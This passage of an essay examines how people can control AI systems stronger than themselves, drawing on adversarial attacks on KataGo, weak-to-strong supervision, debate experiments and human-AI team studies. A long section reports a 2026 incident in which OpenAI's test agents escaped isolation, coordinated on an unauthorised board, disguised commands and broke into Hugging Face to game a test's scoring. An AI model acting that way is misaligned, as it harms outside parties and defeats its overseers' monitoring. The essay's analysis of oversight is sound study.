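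DeepMind's researchers also used their control of the aim to study chess itself. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, compared nine variants of chess, each with a small rule change. One variant has no castling, another lets players capture their own pieces, and another counts stalemate as a win. The researchers trained AlphaZero from scratch on each variant and had it play against itself to see what games between strong human players might look like. Some variants produced fewer draws than ordinary chess, and the value of the pieces varied between variants.

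These researchers didn't need to control the moves, because they wanted to learn how a strong player would play under the new rules. They hoped to find a more interesting game, but they had trained AlphaZero only to win. Its games could show how often a variant ended in a draw, but Kramnik and the others had to judge for themselves whether the games were any good. They could easily set the aim by rewriting a rule, and then had to find out whether the new rule gave them what they wanted.

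### A flaw in superhuman Go programs

By 2022 KataGo was much stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program specifically to beat it. The attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of those games. It could also run KataGo's network on any position to see how it would play, as anyone can with a free program. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

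KataGo looks ahead before each move, and its makers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker beat it in 97.3% of games. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

The attacker wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before KataGo loses the ring. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, analyses a game in which a human could easily have seen and avoided the trap.

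One of the researchers, a strong amateur, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the strategy against several of the best Go programs.

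Yet the attacking program is bad at Go. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so these players can't be ranked in a single order of strength. When people say that a program is better than any human, they usually mean that it beats opponents who play normally. Such a program can still be much worse than a beginner in positions that rarely come up in ordinary play, and an opponent who knows about those positions can steer the game towards them.

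KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. So despite years of wins, its makers lacked the understanding that the tracing condition requires.

### Attempts to remove the flaw

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting a small fraction of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new version, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still using rings.

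Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's extra training on ring positions, which had by then continued for longer. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, and repeated this nine times. The third was a new Go program built with a vision transformer, in case the flaw came from the type of network KataGo used. They trained a new attacker against each defended program.

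| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. This was a new kind of mistake. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more. More search also helped the December 2023 version against the ring attack. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that the attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits.

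The defences made attacks harder to develop, and each new version of KataGo could usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds. But KataGo didn't learn that rings in general can be captured, which an amateur picks up easily. To a human player, the new rings looked much like the old ones and were no harder to deal with. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because it may make a program less likely to explore such positions.

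Morse told Lantz in 2026 that the obvious ring attacks no longer work because the developers have trained KataGo on them. He thinks many other weaknesses exist, though most would be harder for people to understand. He may be right about the familiar attacks, but he gave no test results. The networks that Tseng's team defeated had also been trained on the attacks known at the time, so resistance to known attacks isn't good evidence that a new attacker would fail.

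### The best human against KataGo in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one in Seoul. He had a two-stone handicap, which put him about 18.5 points ahead at the start of each game (*Humans strike back*, The Korea Times, 2026). He lost the first game and won the third by 11.5 points. Before the match, he had said that nobody could currently beat AI in an even game (*World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, International Business Times Australia). Afterwards he said he still wasn't confident that he could beat KataGo consistently, even with two stones.

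Shin didn't use the ring attack, but he had studied KataGo for months, and Morse thinks this helped him in the second game. KataGo started a complicated corner sequence that would be very hard for a human to work out at the board. Shin had already memorised it, partly from KataGo's own analysis, and KataGo's method of choosing moves doesn't account for what a human opponent may have memorised.

The result also depended on how the organisers set up the program. KataGo has a handicap mode, which makes it play more aggressively on the assumption that its opponent can't read as far ahead. It can also keep searching during the opponent's turn. Morse believes some of these features were turned down for the match, and says the sponsors may turn them up next year. Shin thought KataGo's weakness was that it took no desperate risks when it was behind. If Morse is right, this weakness was at least partly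 the organisers' choice, and they can change it without being able to play Go nearly as well as Shin.

### Human and engine teams

A person may still improve a stronger program's play by working with it. In 1998 Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in León in which both men could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier. The computers seem to have removed much of his advantage in calculation, but two short matches can't establish this.

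Freestyle chess tournaments allowed any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a well-known one in 2005 with three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov later argued that they won because they were skilled at directing their programs. They could compare different programs' recommendations and decide which lines deserved more analysis. People can contribute in this way without being able to find better moves than the program.

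It is harder to say when people stopped adding strength. Programs improved a great deal over the following years, which left fewer mistakes for a human partner to correct. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation allows engines, most games at the highest level now end in draws. This suggests that human partners rarely change the result. They may still contribute, though, because a slightly better move may still only lead to a draw if the opponent's engine defends well.

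The evidence that people once helped chess programs play better is also weaker than the famous stories suggest. The freestyle teams differed in their computers, programs and preparation as well as their human members, so a single tournament can't isolate the effect of the human partner. A proper test would enter the same program on the same computer many times, with and without a human partner.

Go shows more clearly when a weaker partner could still be useful. A modest player who had read about ring attacks could have saved the 2022 version of KataGo from many defeats by watching for rings and leaving its other moves alone. He could be weaker than KataGo on average as long as he knew where he was stronger. Shin does something similar at a much higher level. Morse says that Shin, in commentaries on his own games, sometimes points to a move KataGo recommends and explains why he thinks it is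 an error.

### What games leave out

Gerald Tesauro, the creator of TD-Gammon, told IBM that games are convenient for research because they present "closed or trivial problems". The same features limit what we can learn about control from games. A hospital that wants a machine to improve its patients' health, for example, has no rulebook that defines the aim.

Even an agreed way of scoring can produce results people don't expect. Before Wang and colleagues found the ring attack, they trained an attacker that won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. The attacker left a few stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Human players would normally agree that those stones were dead and count the territory for KataGo, but under the computer rules in use it didn't count. The researchers could specify exactly which passes to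 forbid, so they barred KataGo from passing while doing so could still affect the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

KataGo's failures are more informative than its makers' successes. Tseng and colleagues expected Go to be an easy place to build a reliable program, because an attacker has few options on each turn and the program is already far better than people. If defences fail in Go, they will probably be harder to build for systems that deal with the open world. A maker's control of a Go program is much weaker evidence that he could control such systems, because he has never had to limit what the program does outside the game.

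After AlphaGo's mistake at move 79, DeepMind's team could let it play on and study the mistake later, and they lost only one game out of five. A team whose machine was giving patients the wrong drug would have to stop it before they knew what had gone wrong.

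## Experiments with supervisors weaker than the system

Experiments can isolate what a weaker partner or supervisor contributes, which a chess tournament can't. Researchers can give the same task to a person alone, a machine alone and the two together, or have a weaker program supervise a stronger one. Most of these studies measure how good the resulting decisions are. They provide evidence about control of moves or, when the weaker party trains the stronger one, about control of the aim. Few test whether the weaker party could stop or redirect a system already running.

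### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

Chatbot developers have no exact rule for success like the one in chess, so they often train a model to give answers that people rate highly. This works badly if the raters can't tell which answers are good. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a small language model in place of the human supervisor to study how people could supervise models much more capable than themselves.

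In "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (2023), researchers at OpenAI first trained a small model on correct answers to a task. The small model then answered new questions, and they trained a larger model on those answers, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers and used its score as a ceiling. Their measure, performance gap recovered, is the larger model's gain over the small model that supervised it, divided by the gap between the small model and the ceiling. If the small model scores 60, the larger model trained on its answers scores 70, and the ceiling is 80, the larger model has recovered 10 of 20 points, or half the gap.

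A large model can outperform a weaker supervisor whose answers it is trained to copy. Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the large model already has much of the knowledge it needs, so the answers only have to show it which task to do. But the model can also learn the supervisor's mistakes, and it takes experiments to find out which of these happens.

On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, the strong models consistently did better than their supervisors, and the largest often recovered more than half of the gap. When the smallest model supervised the largest, the median recovery was only about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to encourage the strong model to give confident answers, even where they differed from the supervisor's.

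The results were worse for chess puzzles, where the models had to name the best first move. Pupils recovered almost none of the gap when their supervisors were smallest, though they could recover over 40% when the two models were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger pupils recovered a smaller share of the gap, whereas on the language tasks they recovered a larger share. Training in stages helped, with the weakest model training a somewhat larger one, which then trained a larger one still. This method helped only slightly on the language tasks.

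The third task was to predict which of a chatbot's replies people would prefer. The strong models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and training in stages didn't help. Of the three results, this is the most worrying for control of the aim, because developers use such predictions to decide what a chatbot learns to do.

Burns and colleagues also had an answer key, which a real supervisor of a superior machine would lack. Without one, nobody can measure the ceiling or how much of the gap a model has recovered. Using the key, they found that when the two models were far apart in ability, the stronger one often improved at first and then got worse as it picked up its supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points, but nobody could identify that moment without the key.

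The same difficulty affects the method that worked so well on the language tasks. A system that favors its own answers over its supervisor's does better when it is right about the facts, but it is harder to correct when it has misunderstood what the supervisor wants. The supervisor may be unable to tell these cases apart.

Burns and colleagues point out two other ways in which their experiment may have been too easy. Their strong models were trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, but no such text would exist for tasks beyond human ability. Future models may also be better at imitating human mistakes than these models were at imitating those of a small model.

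*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds on the pupil's errors in classification tasks. Even for a strong pupil, the main limits are the supervisor's own quality and training the pupil too closely on the supervisor's answers. The supervisor must also be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tries to identify the questions a strong model can already answer, so that training doesn't have to rely on the weak supervisor for them. The researchers trained a classifier to do this on one set of questions, and it worked to some extent on others, including reading comprehension and mathematics. This is useful, but the supervisor must now trust the classifier on questions whose answers he can't check.

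### When people have the last word

A human supervisor often decides case by case whether to accept a machine's advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well an AI system performed alone, and how well they performed together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the system's recommendation.

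On average, people working with a system did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the system, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but when the system was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the system alone.

Two of the tasks they discuss show the pattern clearly because the same researchers ran both, using the same design and equally accurate systems.

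| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If people had averaged their own opinion with the system's, they could never have beaten both. In the bird experiment, they must have been fairly good at recognizing when the system was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize, plausibly, that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine.

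Overriding a better system made the hotel review results worse. The system alone judged 73 reviews out of 100 correctly, and people's overrides lowered that by four. Suppose they rejected its answer on 20 of the 100 (an invented number). A review is either genuine or fake, so each rejection either corrected a mistake or introduced one, and they must have corrected 8 and introduced 12. They would then have rejected about 30% of the system's 27 wrong answers and only 16% of its 73 right ones. They would have had some ability to tell the two apart, but the system was right so much more often that their overrides still did more harm than good. As with the off switch, deferring to a person helps only where she is less likely to be wrong than the machine.

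The experiments do not establish that people should leave a superior system alone, because they compared average performance on whatever the researchers chose to measure. A doctor who slightly lowers a machine's average accuracy may still be worth having if she catches the rare mistakes that would kill someone. The results also concern control over individual decisions. Someone who is bad at judging single reviews may still be able to notice that complaints have doubled and take the system out of use.

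Combinations showed an average loss when people had to choose among fixed options, and an average gain when they had to create something, such as a text or a picture. The gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Telling people how confident the system was, or explaining its advice, made no significant difference on average.

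These experiments mostly predate chatbots such as ChatGPT. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. But only 54 of the experiments also tested the AI alone, and in those, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced that gap to 0.20.

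Newer systems have therefore not removed the problem, at least in the tasks researchers have studied. The new analysis doesn't show whether the loss still depends on who is better alone, because it reports that comparison only for the gain over people working without AI. It may also contain undetected errors, since the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage.

In the newer studies, combinations of a person and a system did better when the two handled different parts of the task. This doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, but it fits Kasparov's explanation of why two amateurs won at freestyle chess.

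### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

If people override good decisions because they don't understand them, teaching those people may help. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and people didn't, and tested whether the grandmasters could learn them from examples.

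AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had examined and rejected. They looked for a weighting of the numbers that gave a higher total throughout the chosen line than in the rejected ones, or a lower total if the plan was meant to avoid something. This resembles the weighted sum in Samuel's checkers program, except that Samuel's features were named. The researchers preferred weightings that used few of the numbers, and treated each weighting as a possible concept.

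To test whether the candidates were useful for teaching, the researchers gave example positions to an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves in such positions, and checked whether it improved on new ones. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the rest because they weren't distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with games between human grandmasters.

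Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained or named the concepts. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop further, drew a pawn forward to attack it, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's position, which allowed White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead.

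All four participants improved after the lesson. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before it and 24 of 51 afterwards. One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. As a group, they did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

The grandmasters' improvement after the lesson is good evidence that people can learn at least some of a superior program's knowledge. But only four grandmasters took part, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also mention that the lesson may just have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves. A second group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to rule this out. The grandmasters were also among the best players in the world, and a typical supervisor would start much further behind the program.

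The study is also limited as a test of control because it counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the grandmasters were learning to agree with the program. This would help a supervisor who keeps rejecting good moves, but it wouldn't necessarily help her find the program's mistakes. Someone who had learned to play Go exactly as KataGo does might have lost to the ring attack too.

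### Debates before a weaker judge

A supervisor who can't learn enough to judge a machine herself might get help from another machine. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having AI systems debate in front of a judge, hoping that judging an argument is easier than finding the answer. Early tests gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but much less when the judge could see everything. When the text was hidden, part of the benefit may have come from the debaters quoting it.

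Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case. A strong model solves a problem and writes an argument for its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, writes whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. The researchers compared this with a version that had no critic. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2, because a computer can check the answers. Their score gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions.

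| Debaters and judge | Problems | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
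| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers used simpler instructions. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one in eight logic puzzles, but it benefited about as much as judges that could solve far more. A critic can point to an input that makes a program fail, and a judge may be able to check that input even if it could not have written the program.

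Elasky and colleagues think two conditions explain the difference. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's opinion as a claim to check. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But the second condition is a useful warning that an adviser can make a supervisor less careful.

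When debate did help, it mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions. This matters for control of the aim because a developer who rewards wrong solutions trains a model to produce more of them. A single criticism gave most of the benefit, and further exchanges between the debaters added nothing measurable.

Longer debates may be more useful during training, when a model can learn to exploit its judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an experiment that weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning step by step and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts remained most reliable when it saw an answer, a criticism and a reply to the criticism. They were less reliable without the reply, and least reliable when it saw only the answer. The model in training also gave more correct answers with the longer debate.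 In preliminary tests with the normal judge, the reply made no difference. Debate only partly made up for the judge's weakness, since with one criticism the weakened judge was still much less reliable than the normal one.

There is also some evidence that debate becomes less effective as the gap in ability grows. A 2025 study by Joshua Engels and others, cited by Elasky and colleagues, compared four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. For a given gap in ability, debate had the highest success rate, but all four methods did worse as the stronger system improved. The judges in all these recent experiments were programs. The latest results also come from problems with checkable answers, so they don't show whether a critic would help a judge decide if a company's strategy is wise.

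### Advisers who may be lying

The critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiments was free to give its own assessment, but a supervisor would be worse off if some of her advisers wanted her to fail. *Deception Chess* (Zane, November 2023) reported a small trial of this situation with human players. Alex, a weak player, played against a computer with advice from three considerably better players. One of them, Zane, was trying to help him win, and the other two were trying to make him lose. Alex knew this, but not which adviser was helping him.

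Alex won after about two and a half hours, but at the end he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. The liars had given mostly good advice in the first half of the game to gain his trust. One of them even talked him out of a bad queen move that Zane had recommended in good faith. Honest advice can also look like sabotage to someone who isn't good enough to see the point of it. Later in the game, Zane suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position, but everyone found this suspicious and Alex played something else.

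In a second game, Max, a chess beginner, had three advisers, and the skill gap between him and them was much larger than in Alex's game. He lost. Near the end, one of the liars told him to capture a rook in the corner, and the honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder. Max was running out of time and took the rook at once. Afterwards he said he was sure that the adviser who had recommended it was lying.

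Max was always free to choose his own moves, and on this occasion he had also heard the right advice. But the honest adviser couldn't show him in time why it was right. Max could follow only a move or two ahead, so the advisers had to argue from general principles, which a liar can do as easily as an honest adviser.

Two games can't show how often liars would succeed, and the second was a flawed test because Max sometimes misread the notation and played moves nobody had suggested, and he thought there was only one liar. The games also differed in the players, the opponent and the size of the gap, so the gap may not explain why Alex won and Max lost. A better trial would have the same players face the same opponent many times, with and without liars, and with enough time to question the advice.

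## AI agents in use and the laws that require human control

Max lost only a game of chess when he took bad advice, but an AI agent that can run commands on a computer may harm people who have nothing to do with its task. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A week after the break-in ended, OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible.

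The makers of game programs could always stop the game and think. The makers of AI agents can do the same only if they notice soon enough what the agents are doing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on isolated test environments to keep the agents off the internet. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence of events:

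| 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another on a shared software server | |
| 26 May | Had found a way onto the internet | At about this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the server | After an alert, on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
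| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server | OpenAI discovered the takeover and took the server offline |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI had restarted its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in |
| 19–20 July | Took over more of OpenAI's own systems | After another alert, OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the test |
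| 21 July | | OpenAI made the incident public |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents were trying to achieve. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Many agents had to exploit a flaw that turned out not to be exploitable, so they looked for another way to get a passing score.

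Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce answers the scoring program would accept, but they believed the program would also check how they had obtained those answers. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to evade. The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

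OpenAI wanted to measure accurately what its models could do, but the agents pursued a passing score. Wang and colleagues could deal with a similar trick in Go by forbidding certain passes. Listing every way to cheat on a test is much harder when the agents taking it can reach other people's computers.

### How long it took to notice

Wiener argued that the power to stop a machine is of little use without timely information about when to stop it. The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's computers on 11 July, and OpenAI connected the break-in to them nine days later. In the most damaging part of the break-in, they went from one small part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, by OpenAI's account. Nine days is far shorter than the years or generations Wiener feared, but by then OpenAI's power to stop the agents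 was of no use to Hugging Face.

Hugging Face also noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. When Hugging Face announced it, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about separate activity on OpenAI's systems set off an investigation. OpenAI's staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. When told, Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of the credentials.

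Wiener's comparison with a patient who gets no signals from his muscles only partly fits this case, because OpenAI did get signals. A team saw forbidden internet access in May, and the on-call staff knew on 27 June that agents were using the server as a message board. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of detecting incidents didn't realise the message board was significant even after the server went offline in July. The agents had a new message board running within a day or so of the restart. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. Information about a machine helps only if it reaches someone who understands it and can have the machine stopped.

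OpenAI's staff didn't need to be better hackers than the agents to know that breaking into another company was wrong, but they didn't see it happening. AlphaGo's makers had the opposite problem with its 37th move, which they saw at once but couldn't judge. Outside games, people may be able to judge a superior system's worst actions quite easily and still lose control because they find out too late.

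The amount of activity makes this more likely. The agents sent 70,000 messages in about five days. At ten seconds per message, one person would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read them. METR's investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised the command it was running. All of this was on a small scale, but a supervisor who relies on such records depends partly on what the agents leave in them.

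METR's account has limits too. It mainly covers the week from 7 to 13 July, and METR didn't check OpenAI's claims about its own response. OpenAI could remove confidential information, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted.

### Stopping and restarting

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could still shut the agents down. It stopped the test on 20 July, and on 23 July it reported that it had stopped all work using that family of research models. On 25 July it stopped training and using the model behind most of the attack. But on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

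Stopping the agents also didn't undo what they had done. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had found keys and code left behind by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator control. A chess engine leaves behind only a position on the board, but to control an agent's operation, its maker has to know where all the copies are and what they have changed.

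OpenAI also stopped work that had no direct part in the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), it paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned runs were still on hold in mid-August. In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* says that OpenAI now bars internet access during this training. NDTV dates the model's internet access to 2 September, but this may be a misprint for 20 September, when the pause began. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI responded within hours or after more than two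 weeks.

OpenAI also set teams of agents to attack its research systems. The agents escaped from test environments and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then repaired. According to The Tribune, the company said it had found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. This was OpenAI's own assessment, and by late October METR and Redwood had reported several new vulnerabilities. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the break-in at Hugging Face was not an isolated case.

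The pauses are good evidence that a maker can keep control of operation over systems that find flaws its own engineers missed. They are also expensive. OpenAI writes that its new security standards have "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Like the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, a company that loses a lot by stopping may tolerate smaller problems. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so people would depend on some models' warnings to decide when to stop others.

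### What the EU asks of an overseer

OpenAI decided for itself when to pause, but some laws give developers less choice. Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

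Article 14 lists what the system must enable its overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The overseer might be a pathologist supervising the machine that missed Maria's cancer. That machine reads slides better than the pathologist does.

| Ability in Article 14 | Could the pathologist have it? |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies and unexpected performance | Partly. Test results can tell her how often it misses a cancer, and she can see when its results suddenly change, but she can't spot most of its individual errors |
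| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Yes, though this doesn't tell her which results to doubt |
| Interpret its output correctly | Yes, if the maker explains what a result means and how reliable it is |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Yes, but she will often replace a right answer with a wrong one |
| Stop it and bring it to a safe state | Yes, if she learns in time that something is wrong and the hospital can manage without it |

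She could meet most of the list without being able to judge a single difficult slide, because much of it concerns control of operation. The exception is overriding the machine, which would probably make the results less accurate, as it did with the hotel reviews. But Article 14 doesn't require her to override anything, and a hospital could limit her overrides to cases where tests had shown that pathologists do better than the machine, such as a rare type of tumour.

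The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. In most cases nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This helps if people and the system make different mistakes. But if the system confuses two people because their faces look very similar, both reviewers may well make the same mistake.

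None of this would have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, and a test of hacking ability isn't one of its high-risk uses. Article 14 is based on the assumption that an overseer is needed most when customers start using a system, but OpenAI lost track of its agents while it was still testing what they could do.

### Human judgment over weapons

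The AI Act also exempts military systems. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase doesn't mention control or require a person to approve each target. The United States told other governments in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible term, because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and how an army uses it.

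A commander who is worse than the weapon at recognising targets could still meet this standard. She would need to judge whether to send it to a particular place, against what kind of target, and for how long. The directive helps her by requiring the weapon to complete its attack within the time and area she intended, or else break off or request further instructions. These limits partly confine the weapon, as the board confines a chess engine.

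The directive also requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt. The ring attack on KataGo showed that years of wins are no substitute for such tests. An army can run them itself, but enemies will keep looking for weaknesses after it stops testing.

Governments have discussed a shared standard for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Decisions under it need consensus, so a few states can block a rule that most others want. A group of experts from member states agreed on a report on 4 September 2026. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair said the report requires control and human judgment, and measures to ensure that people can understand a weapon's likely effects.

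The order of those words may matter. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". During the final talks, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to apply the word "human" to both judgment and control. A Turkish statement in the United Nations transcripts refers to "control and human judgment", which leaves open whether the control must be human. Turkey added that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. Russia said that states should choose their own forms of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the removal of important paragraphs.

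Drafts from the last months of the talks contained more specific demands. Two were that only a person could change a weapon's targets and mission, and that people could deactivate it. A commander less able than the weapon could meet both as long as she could communicate with it. A third demand would prohibit weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit. The International Committee of the Red Cross supported it in a working paper as a way of applying the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks (ICRC, 2026). The commander could meet this demand for a weapon that hunts ships in a small area of open sea, but probably not for one that can choose among many kinds of action in a city.

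Under the same drafts, weapons should be explainable. This is easy to achieve if a general account of how the weapon works is enough. Explaining each choice a trained network makes may be impossible, but it is closer to what Article 36 wanted when it called for human control over individual attacks.

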